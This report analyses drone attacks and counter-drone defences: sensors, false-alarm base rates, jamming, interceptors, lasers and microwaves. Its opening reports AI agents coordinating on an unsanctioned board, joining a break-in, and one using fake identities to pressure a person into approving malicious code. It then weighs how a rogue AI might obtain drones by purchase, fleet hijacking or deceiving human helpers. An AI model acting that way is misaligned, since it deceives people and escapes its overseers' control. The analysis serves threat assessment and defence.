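In July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation coordinated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the break-in at Hugging Face (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026, for the evaluation group METR and Redwood Research). Later that month the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs. One agent used fake identities to pressure a real person into approving malicious code (AISI, *Incident Report*, 2026).

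Software agents can therefore divide up work and keep a joint project going for days without human direction. In the Hugging Face case, one agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others passed on parts of them. A planner with those abilities could be useful in an attack involving many people and places. But no agent in either incident bought, moved or flew anything.

The agents' methods also don't transfer easily to hardware. Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own task, because the result would help the others. The group loses very little when an agent ruins its run, but a crashed drone has to be replaced and may lead the police to whoever launched it. The agents were also only trying to pass their tests, and AISI had deliberately given its agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber-safety filters. The incidents are good evidence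 that agents will break rules to finish a task, but very weak evidence that one would set out to attack people.

### Three routes to hardware

An AI system could try to get drones by buying them, taking over somebody else's, or getting people to supply and launch them. No AI system is publicly known to have obtained a drone for an attack in any of these ways, so the discussion below is inferred from similar cases.

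An AI system that controlled money and an account could probably order a small drone, which is an ordinary consumer product. The harder part comes after payment, because somebody still has to receive the parcel, charge the batteries and carry the drone to a launch point. An explosive payload is harder to obtain than the drone, with or without AI. Philippi's supplier turned out to be the FBI. Sellers and governments can tighten controls further.

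Taking over an existing fleet would avoid most of the handling. Some police forces and inspection companies keep drones charged in docking stations and launch them remotely, so an intruder in the control system would find aircraft ready to fly. The hard part is getting and keeping access, because an operator who notices can cut the connection or ground the fleet. The drones would also be wherever the owner had put them. Civilian drones normally carry cameras or parcels, but an intruder could still endanger an airliner or crash one into a crowd. Military fleets have weapons, but they should also have much better security. The 2026 incidents show that AI agents can break into computer systems, which makes a takeover more credible than it was a year ago.

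Paying or deceiving people is the route with the best precedent. The drivers in Russia unknowingly delivered armed drones, and Lawfare points out that container hauliers very commonly do not know what they are carrying. A reassuring phone call was enough to calm the driver who found the drones, and a language model can hold a phone conversation. AISI's agent tried something similar in writing but failed because the person it was pressing refused to approve the code. AISI says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases, however.

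The main limit on recruiting people for an attack is that they may become suspicious and report it. Suppose each recruit had a 5% chance of going to the police, independently of the others. The chance that nobody reports the plan would fall from 95% with one recruit to 36% with twenty. The 5% is an invented figure, and patient deception might lower it, but larger attacks need more helpers, and each additional helper increases the risk of exposure.

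Researchers disagree about whether all this would hold a rogue AI back for long. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon of RAND, examines much larger attacks and treats access to physical systems and the ability to operate without human maintenance as demanding requirements for an AI. The air-base operation supports the same caution on a smaller scale, since CSIS attributes its success more to organisation, reconnaissance and logistics than to new technology.

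*AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Holden Karnofsky, 2022) argues that AI systems without bodies could recruit human allies through deception, threats or promises. In the scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025), AI systems direct human workers to build robot factories until machines can do most physical work.

Robots that can unpack a drone and prepare it for flight are still a forecast. Ukraine has reportedly captured a Russian position using only drones and ground robots, but The Decoder notes that no AI system in use there handles everything from finding a target to striking it. *Ukraine Military Situation Report* (Kasapoglu, 2026) describes software that lets a ground robot follow a set route, or turn round and retrace it after losing contact. Those abilities are useful for a supply vehicle, but preparing a drone for flight would require much more.

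Karnofsky's argument about people is much stronger, at least for small attacks. One drone needs one helper, and terrorist groups have long found helpers without AI. For an attack with dozens of drones, the sceptics have the better evidence in late 2026, because the only detailed example took a state security service 18 months and nearly failed more than once. That judgement assumes that people must move and launch the drones, and it will become less secure as more operators keep charged fleets near cities, ready to take off on a remote command.

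## Detecting a drone and deciding whether it is hostile

Drone-detection sensors are fairly good at picking up an object in the air but poor at showing why it is there. Many commercial systems combine several kinds of sensor. *Standardized Evaluation of Counter-Drone Systems* (2025), a paper from the EU-funded COURAGEOUS project, examined 144 systems and found radar in 55% of them, ordinary cameras in 47% and thermal cameras in 35%.

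The ranges below are rough figures for a camera drone weighing about a kilogram, with nothing blocking the view. Terrain, weather and equipment quality can easily halve or double them.

| Sensor | What it measures | Rough range | Detects a drone that emits no radio signal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio-frequency receiver | Signals between drone and pilot | 2–10 km | No |
| Remote ID receiver | The drone's identity broadcast | 0.5–3 km | No |
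| Radar | Echoes of its own radio signal | 1–5 km | Yes |
| Visible or infrared camera | Light or heat | 0.5–2 km, once aimed | Yes |
| Microphone | Propeller noise | 100–500 m | Yes |
| Mobile-phone network | Echoes of signals from phone masts | Not yet established | Yes, in principle |

### Radio receivers and Remote ID

A radio-frequency (RF) receiver picks up the signals between a drone and its pilot. Many products compare these signals with a library of known protocols, which can identify the drone's make and model within seconds. Several receivers can also locate the transmitter. If two receivers each measure a bearing, the transmitter is where the bearings cross. Other systems compare when the same signal reached each receiver, and a difference of one microsecond means the transmitter is 300 m farther from one receiver than from the other. These methods can locate the pilot as well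 as the drone, which is the main advantage of radio receivers over radar and cameras.

The FAA's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Safety Enforcement* (2024), a report to Congress, warns that most detection systems rely too heavily on known signals and may be of little or no use against dark drones, which don't transmit those signals. Near airports and in city centres, other transmitters can drown out a drone's control link. In the United States, using a receiver to capture a drone's communications may also break federal law.

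A Remote ID receiver picks up a compliant drone's broadcast only at fairly short range because the signal is weak. In November 2026 the British government announced a £2 million trial in London of equipment that picks up these broadcasts more accurately and from further away, according to The National's *UK police to get new technology to track drones near airports* (2026).

### Why radar struggles with small, slow objects

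A radar sends out radio waves and measures the echo. The echo's delay gives the drone's distance, and the small change in its frequency (the Doppler shift) gives the drone's speed towards or away from the radar. Radar works in darkness, though heavy rain, fog or snow can make it less effective.

Small drones return faint echoes. Engineers describe the strength of an echo by the target's radar cross-section, σ, which is the area of an ideal reflector that would return the same echo. The signal spreads out on its way to the target and again on its way back, so the received power falls with the fourth power of the distance R:

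received power ∝ σ / R⁴

At the limit of the radar's range, this power equals the weakest echo that the radar can detect. The maximum range is therefore proportional to the fourth root of the cross-section:

maximum range ∝ σ^(1/4)

A light aircraft has a radar cross-section of about 1 m² and a small camera drone about 0.01 m². Detection range scales with the fourth root of the cross-section, so a radar that detects the aircraft at 10 km would detect the drone at about 3.2 km. Doubling the range against the same drone takes 16 times the transmitted power.

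These calculations assume an empty sky. Near the ground, buildings, trees and vehicles return echoes, called clutter, that are far stronger than the drone's. Radars remove most clutter by discarding echoes with no Doppler shift, but that can also remove a hovering drone. If the operator keeps echoes from slow-moving objects, the screen fills with cars, swaying branches and birds. A pigeon or gull can have about the same cross-section and speed as a small drone, and *Acoustic Drone Package Delivery Detection* (2026) lists confusion with birds among radar's main weaknesses. Some radars detect the flicker that spinning propellers add to the echo, but the flicker is fainter than the main echo, so this method works only at shorter range. Buildings also block the beam, hiding any drone behind them.

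### Cameras and microphones

Camera images are the easiest sensor evidence for people to judge. An operator can often tell a drone from a gull on a screen, and can sometimes see whether the drone is carrying something. But cameras are poor at searching. A drone 35 cm across and 1 km away spans 0.02 degrees. On a camera 4,000 pixels wide, that is about one pixel with a 60-degree lens and 40 pixels with a 2-degree zoom lens. The zoom lens shows the drone well but covers a thirtieth of the width, so another sensor usually has to supply the drone's direction.

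Ordinary cameras need light, and haze, fog and rain shorten their range. Thermal cameras pick up the heat of motors and batteries in complete darkness. *Drone Detection with Event Cameras* (2025) describes short-wave infrared cameras as another option that works by day and night.

Microphones can pick up the distinctive hum that a multirotor's propellers make whenever it flies. *EchoHawk* (2026), which describes an acoustic detection system, says that microphones are cheap and, because they only receive, hard to detect or jam. Their main weaknesses are short range and sensitivity to wind and background noise. In one earlier experiment, low-cost microphones reached 99% accuracy at up to 100 m, according to *Acoustic Drone Package Delivery Detection*. Ukraine tracks Shahed-type drones with thousands of microphones, but those drones have loud piston engines, and the size of the network makes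 up for each microphone's short range.

*Acoustic UAV Detection in Battlefield Scenarios* (2026) tested detection software on recordings from real combat. The software's ROC AUC was 97.2% on 2,304 recordings of drones at near or medium distance and 93.8% on 241 recordings of distant ones. ROC AUC is the chance that the software rates a randomly chosen drone recording as more drone-like than a randomly chosen recording without a drone. People estimated the distances from the recordings, so the results don't give a detection range in metres.

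Scores like these are a poor guide to the number of false alarms at a real site, where microphones run all day and drones are rare. *Improving acoustic drone detection generalization through pretraining and data augmentation* (2026) therefore measures how many drones a detector finds when its false-positive rate is 1% or 5%. Even at the 1% rate, a detector that judged each second of sound separately would raise 864 false alarms a day. Test scores can also be too high if clips from one recording session end up in both the training and the test data, because the software may learn to recognise the session instead of the drone. *EchoHawk* examines this problem.

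### Sensing by mobile-phone networks

Phone masts already fill the lower airspace with radio signals, and engineers want to use the echoes as a form of radar, which they call integrated sensing and communication. *Multi-Sensor Integrated Sensing and Communication for Critical Infrastructure Protection* (Thomä, Sommerkorn and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing three or more receivers around a site. Each receiver picks up the mast's signal directly and then, slightly later, its echo from the drone. On a map, the delay puts the drone somewhere on an ellipse with the mast at one focus and the receiver at the other. The drone is where the ellipses from different receivers cross.

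The simulation covered a solar farm in Germany about 500 m across, with a mast roughly 800 m away. Echoes were stronger across the whole site than with a single receiver at the mast, because they had a shorter return trip. For a drone 800 m from the mast and 200 m from a receiver, the shorter return trip makes the echo 16 times stronger, but the smaller antennas in the simulation reduce that gain to a factor of four. The geometry is promising, but the simulation left out clutter and assumed a cross-section of 0.1 m², ten times the figure used above for a small camera drone.

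Lockheed Martin says its NetSense system has detected and tracked drones near Miami using 5G masts with no change to their hardware, according to *5G ağlarında yeni dönem*, an August 2026 article in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ. The article gives no detection rate or number of false alarms to support the company's claim. Lockheed Martin plans pilot projects between the second half of 2026 and early 2027.

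### How combining sensors cuts false alarms

Sensors with different weaknesses can check one another. Typically a radar or radio receiver raises the alarm, a camera turns to the reported position, and an operator looks at the picture.

How well a system with several sensors performs depends on the rule for combining their reports. Suppose that two sensors each detect 90% of drones and each mistake 10% of birds for drones, and that their errors are independent. A system that raises an alarm only when both sensors report a drone mistakes 1% of birds for drones, but it detects only 81% of drones. If it raises an alarm when either sensor reports a drone, it detects 99% of drones but mistakes 19% of birds for drones. Software that weighs the strength of each report can usually do better than both rules.

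*Radar and Acoustic Sensor Fusion using a Transformer Encoder* (2025) reports that a neural network using both radar and sound outperformed earlier methods outdoors, where background noise significantly limited the use of sound alone. Combining sensors helps less when the same conditions weaken all of them. For example, a hill blocks both radar and cameras, and neither kind of radio receiver can detect a drone that transmits nothing.

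### What independent trials have found

Geert De Cubber, a robotics researcher who helped run a counter-drone trial in Belgium, told Janes (2023) that several companies claimed to detect 90% or 95% of drones. Without a standard test, he said, "these performance claims are worthless". The COURAGEOUS project has since published a test method with ten standard scenarios, after trials in Greece, Belgium and Spain.

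Early American tests of drone detection systems went badly. In a July 2018 letter to airports, reported by Bloomberg (Insurance Journal, 2018), the FAA said that some systems had lost track of drones that stopped moving, and that congested airwaves had made some control signals impossible to detect. False alarms were so frequent that the systems needed many staff to monitor them. The FAA advised airports not to buy the equipment.

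In February 2022, the FAA began a much larger programme at five airports. *Section 383 Update and UAS Detection System Process* (Lyons and Patterson, 2024) reports that the programme used 42 drones and 14,772 flights to evaluate 21 detection technologies and nine mitigation technologies. The drones flew five patterns from 13 locations, and the detection equipment included radio receivers, radars and cameras.

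The programme's best-known result, a 62% "success rate" for detection, is the share of technologies that completed the programme (13 of 21), not the share of drones they detected. Some vendors withdrew before signing a contract, and the FAA dropped others, mainly because of radio-frequency problems or poor performance. The slides include no detection rates or false-alarm counts. Defense Daily's *FAA Drone Detection And Mitigation Testing Shows Mixed Results* reported that the FAA was still analysing how well the systems had worked.

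INTERPOL and the Norwegian police tested 17 counter-drone systems at Oslo airport in September 2021, while the airport stayed open. They documented 61 tests over three days by comparing each drone's flight log with a recording of the operator's screen. INTERPOL (2022) reports that the systems were more likely to detect drones from the most popular manufacturers, because every signal library included them. All the drones were unmodified commercial models, and the suppliers' trained staff ran the equipment. A guard at a power plant would probably do worse with the same system, especially against a home-built drone.

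*Regulation and Technology Changes Needed for Drone Detection, Mitigation in US Airspace*, from Mobility Engineering, describes a two-week FAA trial with more than 100 commercial and home-built drones. According to the agency's video, the equipment detected and identified all of them. This is encouraging, but a perfect detection rate means little without the number of false alarms. The DHS test in which a short-range radar rarely identified drones correctly is more informative.

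Buyers should also ask where a test took place. INTERPOL found that suppliers do most of their testing in very open surroundings, unlike the places where customers will use the equipment. It recommends testing at the customer's site and repeating the tests regularly, since a new building can shrink the area a sensor covers.

### How much warning a detection gives

The warning time is the distance at which the site detects the drone, divided by the drone's speed. A drone detected at 2 km and flying straight towards the site at 20 m/s, about the top speed of a camera drone, arrives in 100 seconds. At 40 m/s, which a racing drone can reach, it arrives in 50 seconds.

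Checks use up much of that time. Suppose the system needs 10 seconds to confirm the track, the camera operator needs 15 seconds to find and examine the object, and a call to the person with authority to act takes 30 seconds. That leaves 45 seconds to stop the slower drone, but the faster one would arrive before the checks were finished. If the defender wants to stop the drone at least 500 m from a crowd, the total time available falls from 100 seconds to 75 for the slower drone and from 50 to 37.5 for the faster one.

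A microphone with a range of 100 m gives only five seconds' warning of a drone flying at 20 m/s, so it is of little use unless it is placed well outside the fence. A radio receiver that detects a control link 5 km away gives more than four minutes and may also locate the pilot. A radio receiver is therefore a sensible first purchase for most sites, though radar is needed to detect drones that transmit no radio signals.

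### Why most alarms about hostile drones will be false

Nearly all drones near civilian sites are harmless, so even an accurate classifier will usually be wrong when it flags one as hostile. Suppose that 1,000 drones enter a site's airspace without permission, that one of them is hostile, and that a classifier flags 95% of hostile drones and 5% of harmless ones. It will probably flag the hostile drone, but it will also flag about 50 of the 999 others, so only about 2% of its alarms will be real.

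The rate of one in a thousand is invented, but the true rate does seem low. Authorities detected 236 drones in restricted airspace around three Super Bowls from 2019 to 2021. The FAA report lists 84 legal enforcement actions by the agency and criminal charges against five people, but no attack. Zero attacks among 236 drones is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.3%.

On 4 August 2026, a drone carrying a bomb turned up near the runway at Leipzig/Halle airport in Germany, but a faulty detonator kept the bomb from exploding, according to The National. German airports had reported 226 drone incidents in the previous year, according to CAPA's *DFS implements drone detection system at Stuttgart Airport*.

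COURAGEOUS gives a much higher rate, attributing 10% of the more than 200 European incidents it reviewed to terrorists or other hostile actors. At that rate, the same classifier would be right in about two alarms out of three. But people are more likely to record an alarming incident than a hobbyist's drone straying over a fence, so 10% is almost certainly too high for the drones that a site's sensors would detect.

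A second check helps if its errors are independent of the first check's. Suppose a camera operator also recognises 95% of hostile drones and clears 95% of the harmless ones that the classifier flagged. About 2.5 false alarms would remain, and roughly one alarm in four would be real. But the two checks together would miss almost 10% of hostile drones.

A single alarm therefore justifies small steps, such as pointing a camera at the drone or sending a guard to find the pilot, but not evacuating a stadium.

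### Evidence of intent

People have to infer a drone's purpose from whatever other evidence they have, often in less than a minute.

Guards can clear a drone most quickly if it broadcasts Remote ID and the site keeps a list of expected flights to check it against. For other drones, the best evidence usually comes from the pilot. A pilot who lands when a guard asks is very unlikely to be an attacker. However, the FAA says that finding pilots in real time has been difficult, and a guard can rarely reach one within 100 seconds unless staff are already posted around the site.

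The flight path is a weaker clue to intent. A drone heading fast and straight for a transformer is more worrying than one circling a car park, but a hobbyist may also fly straight towards a stadium to get a good view. A camera may show an object under the drone without showing whether it is a parcel or a bomb. Sound can help at short range. *Acoustic Drone Package Delivery Detection* describes a system that uses propeller noise to detect when a drone delivers a package.

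Information from outside the site can matter more than any sensor reading. If a credible police warning raises the chance that an intruding drone is hostile from one in a thousand to one in ten, the chance that the classifier's alarm is real rises from 2% to 68%, even if the drone and the sensor readings are the same.

Software may eventually take over some of this judgement. *DroneShield-AI* (2026) describes a program that infers intent from a drone's behaviour, but tests this inference on simulated flights. Recordings of real attacks on civilian sites are scarce, so such programs mostly learn what their designers expect an attack to look like.

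INTERPOL advises police and site owners to agree on their responses before an incident. For example, they might decide to send a guard to check on a lone drone with valid Remote ID. If an unidentified drone were heading for the transformers at 40 m/s during a police alert, staff would immediately notify whoever has the power to stop it.

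## Ways of stopping a drone and their side effects

A defender can interfere with the signals a drone needs, through jamming, spoofing or protocol takeover, or attack the aircraft itself with nets, interceptor drones, guns, lasers or microwaves. This difference matters more than range or price because attacking the radio link doesn't affect a drone that flies without one, using preset waypoints, a fibre-optic cable or onboard vision. Jamming satellite navigation affects only drones that rely on it.

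The figures below are rough, and most are for small drones in clear view. The costs cover only what one use consumes, and the equipment costs far more. Analysts told Reuters that sophisticated counter-drone technology can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and does not always work.

| Means | Rough range | Drones at once | Cost per use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming the control link | 1–5 km | All that use the jammed frequencies | Electricity |
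| Jamming or spoofing satellite navigation | One to tens of kilometres | All in range that rely on satellites | Electricity |
| Protocol takeover | 1–5 km | One or a few | Electricity |
| Net gun | Up to 100 m | One | Tens to hundreds of dollars |
| Interceptor drone | Up to 20 km | One per interceptor | $2,000–5,000 per launch |
| Gun with programmable ammunition | 1–4 km | One at a time | Thousands of dollars |
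| Laser | One to a few kilometres | One at a time | About $3 |
| High-power microwaves | Tens of metres to 1 km | Several, if they are close together | Less than $1 |

### Jamming or taking over the control link

A jammer works when its noise is strong enough at the drone's receiver to drown out the pilot's commands. Both signals weaken with the square of the distance, so the ratio between them is:

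jamming ÷ pilot's signal = (P_jammer ÷ P_pilot) × (d_pilot ÷ d_jammer)²

P is the power that each transmitter sends towards the drone, and d is its distance from the drone. Suppose the pilot stands 3 km from the jammer. When the drone is 1 km from the pilot and 2 km from the jammer, the jammer needs four times the pilot's power to match the pilot's signal at the drone. By the time the drone is 500 m from the jammer, the ratio of the jammer's signal to the pilot's has risen a hundredfold. Jamming therefore usually gets easier as the drone approaches, but the defender has less time left.

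One jammer can affect many drones, but it doesn't control what they do next. Many consumer drones land or return to their take-off point when they lose their control link. Others hover, and a drone with onboard guidance may keep flying.

US soldiers on the Mexican border jam some drones to send them back, but the same drones sometimes return, according to CBS News' *Drone activity at U.S.-Mexico border drops 75% after U.S. uses laser weapon*. Troops had tracked one of them past the same overlook three times before the reporters arrived. Returning drones matter less at a stadium, which needs protection for only a few hours, than at a border post or a power plant.

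Many drones use the same frequencies as Wi-Fi, so a jammer at a stadium could cut off ticket scanners, payment terminals and wireless security cameras. A jammer that covers a wider band to stop home-built drones on unusual frequencies may also disrupt mobile phones and emergency radios. DefenseScoop's *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety* (2026) points out that jamming can also affect the radars, communications and GPS of passing airliners. Reuters reports that this makes jamming unsuitable around airports.

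Protocol takeover causes much less disruption. The defender's equipment recognises the drone's radio protocol, sends commands that the drone accepts as its pilot's, and lands it in a safe place. The drone doesn't crash, so investigators can examine it intact. But the equipment must support the protocol and get past any encryption, and a software update from the manufacturer can make a working method useless. Takeover therefore works best on popular consumer models, which careless pilots are most likely to fly.

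The FBI and state and local police seized more than 700 drones during the 2026 World Cup, according to FBI director Kash Patel, quoted by MeriTalk. He did not say how many they seized by taking control of the drone and how many by finding the pilot, so the figure is better evidence of how common intrusions are than of how well takeover works.

### Jamming and spoofing satellite navigation

Satellite navigation signals reach the ground at roughly a ten-thousandth of a trillionth of a watt, so a modest transmitter can drown them out over a wide area. Jamming leaves the drone without a satellite position, while spoofing gives it a false one.

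A drone that loses its satellite signal may still navigate by inertial sensors, but their errors grow as it flies. If the error is 2% of the distance flown without the signal, a drone jammed 50 km from its target would miss by about 1 km, while one jammed 1 km away would miss by only 20 m, which may be close enough to hit a large building. Satellite jamming therefore works best far from the target, where a site operator is least likely to have equipment. It has little effect on a drone whose pilot steers by live video over radio or cable, and none on a drone that navigates entirely by onboard vision.

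Spoofing can steer a drone away from a site, but the defender may not know where it will come down. An armed drone diverted from a refinery could hit nearby houses.

Aircraft and ships navigate by the same satellites as drones, and many phone networks and power companies use them to keep time. In January 2022, a single transmitter unrelated to drones disrupted GPS near Denver for about 33 hours, and the FAA warned pilots that reception might be unreliable within 50 nautical miles (93 km) of the city's airport. Jamming satellite signals to protect a site is likely to have similar effects well beyond the site's fence.

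### Nets and interceptor drones

A net gun fires a net that tangles the propellers. Its range is only about 100 m, so the guard has one shot or perhaps two at an approaching drone. Some nets carry a parachute to slow the drone's fall. Other systems put the net on an interceptor drone, which can tow the captured drone away. Towing is the safest physical method near people, if the interceptor is fast enough to catch the drone and strong enough to carry it. A net cannot stop a Shahed-136, which has more than a thousand times the kinetic energy of a small camera drone when both are at full speed.

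Most of Ukraine's interceptor drones ram the target or explode beside it rather than using a net. According to an Asia Times column reposted in BrothersJudd Blog's *PRETTY FANCY SHOWER CURTAIN RINGS* (2026), one model, the Sting, has a speed of 343 km/h, a working radius of about 20 km and a price of $2,100. A pilot flies it, but newer versions can lock on to the target's outline and finish the interception themselves.

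Speed determines which drones an interceptor can catch. Starting 5 km behind a Shahed flying at 180 km/h, a Sting interceptor would catch it in just under two minutes and fly about 10 km. Catching a jet-powered model flying at 300 km/h would take seven minutes and 40 km, twice the Sting's working radius. The pilot therefore has to launch early and meet the faster drone from the front. *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills* (Katola, 2026) describes a faster interceptor that has already brought down some jet-powered drones.

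Published success rates for interceptor drones range from 24% to 95%, probably because people count different things. Specialist Ukrainian brigades claim 95%, according to the Asia Times column. Military Times' *Novel interceptor drones bend air-defense economics in Ukraine's favor* (2026) reports that President Zelenskyy put the average at over 60%. The article also reports that interceptors flew about 6,300 sorties in February 2026 and destroyed more than 1,500 drones, roughly one for every four sorties. The sorties probably include flights where the pilot never found a target, while the higher rates may cover only attacks on a drone in view.

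A site should plan with the lower rate, because it needs an interceptor and a pilot ready for every launch. Military Times puts the price of an interceptor at $3,000 to $5,000. If every sortie used one up, each kill would cost $12,600 to $21,000. That is less than the $35,000 or more that Russia pays for a Shahed, and far less than the $3 million price of a Patriot missile.

The Sting's maker counts more than 15,500 drones destroyed between October 2025 and September 2026, according to UA.News' *Ukrainian Sting interceptors destroyed more than 15,000 Russian drones in one year* (2026). The company benefits from a high count and does not report the number of launches, but even half that total would be far more field experience than lasers or microwaves have. Nearly all of this experience comes from large drones flying long distances over a country at war, so it is very useful for protecting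 a power plant in such a country but of little use for protecting a stadium from quadcopters.

When an interceptor hits its target, both aircraft fall. Debris from intercepted drones caused the fires at Fujairah. Even a small drone can injure someone. A one-kilogram quadcopter falling at 15 m/s has about 110 joules of kinetic energy, while the FAA's rules for routine flights over people use injury thresholds of 15 and 34 joules.

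### Guns and programmable ammunition

A gun has to point at where the drone will be when the shell arrives. A shell may take about a second to travel 1 km, and a Shahed moves 50 m in that time. Ordinary bullets must also hit the drone directly. With programmable ammunition, a device at the muzzle sets the fuse as each shell leaves the barrel, so the shell bursts just in front of the drone and releases a cloud of pellets.

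Guns work against drones with any type of guidance, but their crews need time to react. Katola reports that faster Russian drones can leave Ukraine's mobile gun crews as little as six seconds to react, down from about a minute. A shotgun is a cheap last resort against small drones within about 50 m.

A heavy machine-gun bullet that misses a drone can travel more than 6 km. Shells that destroy themselves in the air are safer, but their fragments still fall. A spokesperson for Hensoldt, a German radar maker, told Reuters that machine guns are unusable near civilian infrastructure. That is right for an airport or a city, but slightly overstated for a remote power plant in wartime.

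### Lasers

A laser weapon holds a beam on one spot on a drone until the heat destroys an essential part. When soldiers demonstrated one to CBS News over an empty field in Texas, the beam was invisible and the reporters saw only a brief flash. The drone came down with a damaged propeller and no battery, but investigators could still have identified it.

A laser needs clear air and has to stay on its target, and it can attack only one drone at a time. A laser that reached 2 km and needed five seconds for each drone, including the time to aim at the next, could stop 20 drones flying towards it at 20 m/s, but only eight at 50 m/s. Rain and water vapour weaken the beam, so a site in a wet climate would need another method for rainy or humid days.

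The best field evidence for lasers comes from the US Army on the Mexican border. Over ten days from 25 August 2026, its lasers took down 11 suspicious drones, out of about 300 that the military had stopped by all means since January. Officers told CBS News that drone activity in the Rio Grande Valley then fell by roughly 75%, but they did not give daily counts and acknowledged that the cartels may have changed their routes. The 11 drones are good evidence that the lasers work outside a test range, but less than two weeks of data is too little to show that they deter drone flights.

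AeroVironment, which makes the laser, says a shot costs about $3. The weapon costs $17.4 million to $25 million, according to a newsletter that CBS News cites. Even the lower price works out to $17,400 per drone if the laser shoots down 1,000 of them, so a laser is cheap only for a site that expects thousands of drones, and very few civilian sites do.

A laser beam that misses the drone keeps going and could endanger a pilot far behind it. The infrared light these weapons typically use can injure people's eyes before they notice anything, and reflections off the drone can be dangerous too. The FAA wanted to review the Army's laser before anyone used it over Texas because of the risk to pilots.

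### The El Paso closure

On the night of 10 February 2026 the FAA closed the airspace over El Paso, Texas, up to 18,000 feet (about 5,500 m). The closure was supposed to last ten days, but the agency lifted it within hours under pressure from the White House. Demirjian reported in the New York Times (*FAA says military can use anti-drone lasers in U.S. airspace*) that US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) officers had fired a laser borrowed from the Pentagon at what turned out to be a metallic balloon.

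Early accounts differed. According to The Texas Tribune (2026), the Trump administration said that the FAA and the Pentagon had been stopping a cartel drone incursion. An unnamed official told NPR, in a report carried by Michigan Public (2026), that CBP had shot down a suspected cartel drone. Two weeks later, OPB's *US military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026) stated that the shot had not hit a target. The balloon is the best-supported explanation, since both the New York Times and DefenseScoop reported it after the initial confusion, and no agency has publicly shown a drone.

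Members of Congress focused mainly on coordination. Senator Maria Cantwell (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote after a classified briefing that the agencies' leaders had acknowledged serious failures. She called the incident the first known use of a counter-drone laser in the United States outside controlled conditions, and said that deploying the laser without adequate coordination with the FAA probably broke the law. The committee's Republican chairman, Ted Cruz, agreed that coordination had been far below standard.

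Later in February, soldiers near Fort Hancock, about 50 miles from the site of the first shot, used a laser to bring down a CBP drone. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, FAA sign safety agreement over counter-drone laser* (2026) reports that CBP had launched it without telling the military. The FAA closed more airspace, though this time commercial flights continued.

In both incidents, the laser seems to have worked, but its operators misidentified the target. The harm to the public came from the airspace closures. El Paso's mayor said medical evacuation flights had to divert to Las Cruces, about 45 miles away, according to the Washington Examiner's *Cause of El Paso airspace closure in dispute*. Anyone planning to use a laser near an airport should consider the possible loss of flights, even if the beam never touches an aircraft.

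The government then tested a similar Army laser at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico on 7 and 8 March. Testers fired it at the fuselage of an old Boeing 767 for up to eight seconds at its maximum effective range, and a military spokesperson said it caused no structural damage. They also flew aircraft behind simulated targets to check that the laser would not fire. DefenseScoop's *Inside a 'first of its kind' counter-drone laser test* (2026) describes one unplanned case in which the laser shut itself down because an airliner many miles away, bound for Albuquerque, had come within about one degree of its line of aim.

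On 10 April the FAA (2026) announced that such lasers "do not pose undue risk to passenger aircraft". The test supports part of that claim. The automatic shut-off protects airliners well, because they broadcast their positions and the laser system detects those broadcasts, but some light aircraft may legally fly without broadcasting. The fuselage test is weaker evidence, since a beam is more concentrated at short range than at maximum range, and undamaged metal does not show that the beam is safe for a pilot's eyes. The agencies have not released the results. As Demirjian notes, the FAA did not say whether the laser is harmless to aircraft or only safe in the way the military uses it.

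In November five federal departments agreed that the FAA would assess the safety of proposed counter-drone systems before deployment. The FAA may still restrict airspace if it wants more protection, according to DefenseScoop. Better coordination should prevent surprise closures, but some planned closures may still be necessary.

### High-power microwaves

A high-power microwave weapon sends out a strong radio beam that induces voltages in a drone's wiring and damages or disrupts its electronics. Unlike a jammer, it doesn't depend on the drone using a radio signal, so it works against every type of guidance. The beam is wide enough to hit several drones at once.

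Its main weakness is range. The beam spreads out as it travels, so its intensity S at distance R is:

S = P × G ÷ (4πR²)

P is the transmitted power and G is the antenna gain, which measures how tightly the antenna focuses the beam. Doubling the range takes four times the power. Jafari and Anbarjafari (2026), in *A Multi-Physics Simulation Framework for High-Power Microwave Counter-Unmanned Aerial System Design*, simulated a 25-kilowatt weapon with a small dish against consumer drones. The weapon disabled 51% of drones at 20 m and 13% at 40 m, based on 10,000 simulated shots at each distance with random variations in aim and in the drone's wiring. Concentrating the power into short pulses increased the range, but the paper gives two different distances for a 90% success rate at the same peak power, 88 m and about 45 m. These results are useful as a guide to the physics but not for predicting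 how a real product will perform.

Built systems seem to do better. Britain's Ministry of Defence said in April 2025 that a truck-mounted radio-frequency weapon had defeated more than 100 drones in trials, with a range of up to 1 km and a cost of about 10 pence a shot. In August 2025 the American company Epirus said that its Leonidas system had disabled all 61 drones in a demonstration, 49 of them at the same time. These are the strongest public results against groups of drones for any method covered here. But they come from a buyer and a seller, and neither published enough detail to show how the weapon would perform at different distances or against drones with better-protected electronics.

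The beam can also damage other electronics, such as the control equipment it is supposed to protect at a substation, or parked aircraft at an airport. People need protection from it too. At the intensity Jafari and Anbarjafari simulated, the beam would exceed the international guideline for prolonged public exposure out to about 160 m, several times the distance at which it reliably stops a drone. A burst of a few seconds is less of a concern because the guideline averages exposure over 30 minutes, but someone with a pacemaker should not be in the beam at all.

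### Matching the method to the drone and the place

Takeover is the best choice for piloted consumer drones wherever the law allows it, because it does the least damage if the drone turns out to be harmless. For a drone without a radio link, a site needs a physical method, and the right one depends largely on what is below the drone.

In the table, "yes" under a guidance type means the method can work against a drone guided that way, provided the drone is in range and not too large or fast. The last three columns show whether the side effects are acceptable. "Flights stopped" means the method is acceptable at a runway only after controllers have cleared the airspace, and "last resort" means it makes sense only if the drone is very likely to kill people.

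| Means | Live radio link | Satellite waypoints | Fibre-optic cable | Onboard vision | Open ground | Runway | Crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming the control link | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | No | Last resort |
| Jamming or spoofing satellites | Rarely | Yes, if early enough | Rarely | No | With care | No | Last resort |
| Protocol takeover | Known protocols | No | No | No | Yes | With care | Yes |
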